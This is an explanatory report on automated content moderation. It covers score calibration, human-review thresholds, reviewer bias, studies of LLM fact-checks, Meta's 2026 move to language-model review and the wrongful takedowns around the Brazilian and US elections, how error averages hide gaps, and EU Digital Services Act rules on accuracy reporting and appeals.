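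A model's scores can be well calibrated in testing but badly wrong in use if violations are much rarer on the platform than in the test set. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on a test set in which half the posts are violations, and a platform then uses it on posts of which 1% are. In the test set, there are four violations for every permitted post among posts that score 0.8. On the platform, permitted posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so the odds that a post with the same score is a violation are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. This assumes that violations and permitted posts otherwise look the same in both places. A post on the platform would need a score of about 0.9975 to have an 80% probability of being a violation.

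A platform can correct miscalibrated scores by having people label a random sample of its own posts at each score level, then replacing the score with the share that violated the policy. With 400 labeled posts near a given score, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points if the true share is 80%. The platform has to repeat this when the model, the policy or the mix of posts changes. It also has to check important groups separately, because Surana's classifier was far better calibrated for comments that mentioned no group than for comments about Jewish people. Asking a language model how confident it is doesn't replace the labeling, because its stated confidence is often well above its accuracy.

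### Sending the uncertain posts to people

A platform can also pay someone to look. Suppose reviewers are always right and each review costs r, in the same units as the mistakes. Review is cheaper than leaving a post up when p × M is greater than r, and cheaper than removing it when (1 − p) × W is greater than r. The platform should therefore send a post to a reviewer when:

r ÷ M < p < 1 − r ÷ W

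Reviewers' time is limited, so r has to include more than wages. A platform with too few reviewers can raise r until its staff can review all the posts between the two limits. The table shows this for an invented platform with a million posts a day, 970,000 of which score below 0.2. The example gives a missed violation a weight of 1 and a wrongful removal a weight of 4, and assumes each reviewer judges 500 posts a day.

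| Cost of a review (r) | Scores sent to reviewers | Posts a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 26,000 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 12,000 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 5,000 | 10 |

As the number of reviewers falls, the band of scores sent to human review narrows around 0.8, where the model's estimate is least useful for deciding whether to remove a post or leave it up. If this platform cut its reviewers from 52 to 10, another 18,000 posts a day would stay up without review and another 3,000 would be removed automatically. If the scores were calibrated and spread evenly within each range, that would add about 6,600 missed violations and 275 wrongful removals a day.

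Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge one in ten violating posts and one in ten permitted posts, even free review reduces the total harm only when the probability of a violation is between about 0.31 and 0.97. Below 0.31, reviewers would do more harm by removing permitted posts than good by catching violations.

### What reviewers can't fix

Reviewers never see a harmless post with a score of 0.99 or a coded threat with a score of 0.01, so they can't correct those mistakes. A platform should therefore send reviewers a small random share of the posts outside the band, mainly to find out how often the model is confidently wrong.

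Human reviewers can also share the model's bias. In a 2019 annotation experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers were more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when they knew nothing about the speaker. A reviewer who sees only the text of a post is in the same position. Showing reviewers the earlier messages in the conversation may help. But review can't correct a bad rule, and restoring a post two days later doesn't recover the audience it would have had.

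Human review corrects few of the model's errors if reviewers usually defer to the model. To guard against this, a platform can have reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict and explanation. It can also mix in posts it knows the model misjudged and count how often reviewers notice the error.

### How verdicts change what readers believe

Experiments with ordinary readers show how a wrong verdict can mislead them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw checks written by people, some saw checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see the ChatGPT checks. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a participant believed minus the share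 of false headlines they believed.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Requiring readers to see ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, but this difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that AI fact-checks reduced discernment overall.

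When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because its answers often contained phrases such as "It is possible that". The first estimate comes from only four headlines and the second from only two. They still suggest that an abstention can do harm once the public can read it, and that a platform may do better to send an undecided claim to a person than to publish the model's answer.

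The comparison with human fact-checks also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the checks. The human checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed so few true headlines that it had little chance to match that benefit. Participants also knew when a check came from ChatGPT, whereas those who saw human checks were told only that they would receive fact-checking information.

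More recent evidence is more favorable. In two experiments with 705 people, chatbots with different political leanings significantly changed trust in headlines, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the reader's. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, but wrong and inconclusive answers also changed trust.

The results are compatible if readers respond to the verdict whether or not it is right. The benefit then depends mostly on accuracy. If right and wrong verdicts move beliefs equally far, a checker that is right 90% of the time has 80% of the net effect of a perfect one, because the 10% of verdicts that are wrong cancel the benefit of another 10% that are right. None of these experiments tested professional moderators, who have a written policy and more practice but far less time for each post.

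### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta began a large shift away from human review in 2026. In March, it announced more advanced enforcement systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, *Fortune*). By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to the *Financial Times*. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

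Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The 13% is relative, so if reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong, but if reviewers got 300 wrong, the models would get 261 wrong. Total errors can also rise if the models make more decisions. A system that makes 13% fewer errors per decision but 20% more decisions makes about 4% more errors overall.

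The gains probably differ by category. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, published in March, Meta (2026) said that its AI systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Solicitation and scams are commercial activities with recurring patterns. Sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and political insults are harder, and results on some of them could be worse even with an average gain of 13%.

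The models may also have learned reviewers' mistakes. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it had trained on human moderators' decisions. A model can be more consistent than the people it learned from and still repeat an error that most of them made. As Meta cuts reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions to train on.

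Some Meta employees object to the pace of the company's move to AI moderation. The bdnews24 article *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* investigation, describes "skeleton teams" after layoffs that cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Workers said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate content quickly while giving users few ways to appeal. Meta denied political bias and said users can appeal.

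The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise is worth investigating, but such counts can also grow because more people know where to report a takedown, and they don't show which system removed the accounts.

Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took a middle position in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the potential for fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would address the employees' complaint about other languages far better than a single global average would.

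### Which systems failed in the autumn

Several errors during the Brazilian and US election campaigns drew attention to Meta's automation. The errors involved different systems, and the public evidence doesn't link any of the wrongful restrictions to the new language models.

| What happened | Meta's explanation | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Comments calling the Brazilian candidate Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" appeared in translation as "future president" | Technical error | Automatic translation |
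| President Lula's campaign said Meta had limited the sharing of some of his posts | Technical error | Not clear |
| The protest coalition No Kings lost its Instagram account during its October 17 events | A false alarm about unusual activity | Network security |
| Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon lost an Instagram page for Latino voters during a rally | Automation error | Not clear |

The No Kings case is the clearest. The account went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and stayed offline for about 90 minutes. The organizers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). Meta first blamed a high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Wallace reports, it blamed a false alarm in its network security, set off by a tool using Claude that was scanning profiles and posts in rapid bursts.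 If that explanation is correct, a language model triggered the alarm but didn't decide to suspend the account, and interpreting the coalition's posts more accurately wouldn't have prevented the error.

Nixon's page, Latinos Con Angie, went down a week before the election. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that Instagram cited its rules on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until April 2027 to appeal. The page was back by the next morning, but having six months to appeal is of little use to a campaign so close to an election.

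In Brazil, the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. On October 15, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied treating them unequally. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined the company's explanation. Such a difference is a good reason to demand the records, but it doesn't prove intent, because a technical fault can affect one account and not another. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment.

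An earlier group of wrongful bans is equally hard to attribute. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion in March over alleged fraud and rejected her appeal a week later. A Meta spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about.

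If Meta's explanations are right, these cases provide little evidence about whether language models judge posts better than people. But the explanations depend almost entirely on Meta's word, and its account of the No Kings suspension changed overnight. The cases do show that a platform needs safeguards for every automated system that can silence an account. Meta told the Brazilian court that its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. That is fast for human review, but No Kings was offline for less than two hours. During an election, a person should approve any non-urgent suspension of a prominent account before it takes effect.

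### An average hides who bears the errors

Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions, 95,000 about posts in English and 5,000 about posts in a less common language, and get 10% wrong in each. A language model then reduces the total from 10,000 errors to 8,700, a 13% improvement. It could do so while doubling the error rate in the smaller language:

| | Errors by reviewers | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|
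| English (95,000 decisions) | 9,500 (10%) | 7,700 (8.1%) |
| Smaller language (5,000 decisions) | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,700 |

Meta's figure and its employees' complaint about languages other than English could therefore both be correct.

The same problem affects Meta's published precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. But Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook each quarter and fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam at 92% precision and 8 million posts for violence at 50% precision, overall precision would be 91%, even though half the removals for violence were wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against applying the overall figure to a single category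 for this reason. The company calculates separate figures internally, and publishing them would make the average much more useful.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), mistaken removals amount to about one in ten removals but fewer than one in 1,000 posts. The smaller figure is reassuring for someone who posts holiday photographs but not much help to people who write about sex education or armed conflict, because their posts are more likely to resemble violations.

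### What to record and sample after launch

A platform can't explain or correct a decision if it keeps only the result. For each decision, it should record the post and context that the model received, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the score and threshold, the action and its time, and any human review or appeal. Translation, security and spam systems need the same records. With such records, the Brazilian court could have checked which system restricted which account. The records are sensitive, so the platform also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

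People have to label a random sample of decisions to find out which were wrong, because records alone don't show this. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company relabels a sample of the content it has acted on, sometimes using two people and a third to settle disagreements. This method measures wrongful removals but not missed violations, because the sample excludes posts that were left up.

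Violations are so rare among those posts that a simple random sample would find few of them. A platform can sample more heavily at higher scores and then correct for it by counting each violation found as 1 ÷ s violations, where s is the share of posts sampled. Take the invented platform with 24 reviewers, which leaves up every post that scores below 0.4:

| Score | Posts left up | Share sampled | Violations found | Estimated total |
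|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 970,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 12,000 | 1 in 20 | 180 | 3,600 |

The estimate is 5,600 missed violations a day. The top row is very uncertain because two violations in a sample are compatible with a true total from about 240 to 7,200. Pooling a month of samples would narrow the range.

Daily or weekly samples also catch sudden failures that a quarterly average can hide. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

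The labels need checking as well. Meta's estimates of how much nudity and bullying people saw rose in the third quarter of 2025 largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, they may make the same mistakes in both jobs, which would make the measured error rate too low. People should label at least part of every sample without seeing the model's answer.

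### What European law requires

The European Union's main law on platforms, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), gives users rights over individual decisions and requires companies to report on their systems:

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation |
| 17 | Tell affected users the reasons for a restriction, including any use of automated means |
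| 20 | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision |
| 21 | Engage with certified out-of-court bodies when a user takes a dispute to one |
| 42 | For the largest platforms, break down the accuracy figures by official EU language |

Article 15 sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't specify whether "error" means the share of removals that were wrong, the share of permitted posts removed or something else. Two platforms could therefore report figures that measure different things. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for the reports, which makes comparison easier but doesn't correct for differences in sampling or labeling. The breakdown by language could reveal gaps that an average hides, but the law requires no similar breakdown by dialect, race or gender.

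Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from relying solely on automated means. Constantin describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated. Hanson ran the business from Portugal, which is in the EU, so a rejection with no person involved would be hard to reconcile with the rule. In its March announcement, Meta said people would keep playing "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts, which could mean that a person decides every appeal or only oversees the system that does.

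### Why appeals give a skewed picture

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. The error rate across all moderation decisions may be different, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, and many never appeal.

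Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 100 of the removals in each group are wrong. In the first group, half the people with a wrongful removal appeal, as do a tenth of the others. People in the second group are less familiar with the process and appeal a fifth as often. If every appeal gets the correct answer, the results are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
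| Wrongful removals | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Appeals | 140 | 28 |
| Successful appeals | 50 (36%) | 10 (36%) |

The true error rate is 10% in both groups, but 36% of appeals succeed. Counting successful appeals would make the first group appear to suffer five times as many mistakes as the second. A platform that retrained its model on those cases would mostly learn from the first group, because it complains more.

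Some people who want to appeal can't. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users with disabled accounts often find the appeal process opaque, impractical or unavailable. Automating appeals can also distort the reversal rate. If the model that removed a post also judges the appeal, it may repeat its mistake, and the resulting low reversal rate can be mistaken for evidence of accuracy.

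Outside reviewers avoid that problem but see an even smaller selection of cases. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, judges whether platforms followed their own policies. From April 2025 to March 2026, it overturned 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 decisions for which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
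|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In another 7,378 cases, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Including these would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they are evidence of poor cooperation rather than wrong decisions. Most of these default rulings concerned suspended accounts, so the 35% figure comes from the few suspensions that platforms let the centre examine.

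In hate speech cases, the centre disagreed with 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave posts up and 45% of 77 decisions to remove them. These rates come from disputed cases and don't distinguish automated from human decisions. But a platform that makes both kinds of mistake can't fix them by moving its threshold, because that reduces one kind and increases the other. It would need better judgments, which could come from a better model, more context or more reviewers.

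A successful dispute may also come too late or change nothing. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average and don't bind the platforms. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the centre complained that platforms had often rejected its decisions or not responded, so most of the violating content in those cases stayed online.
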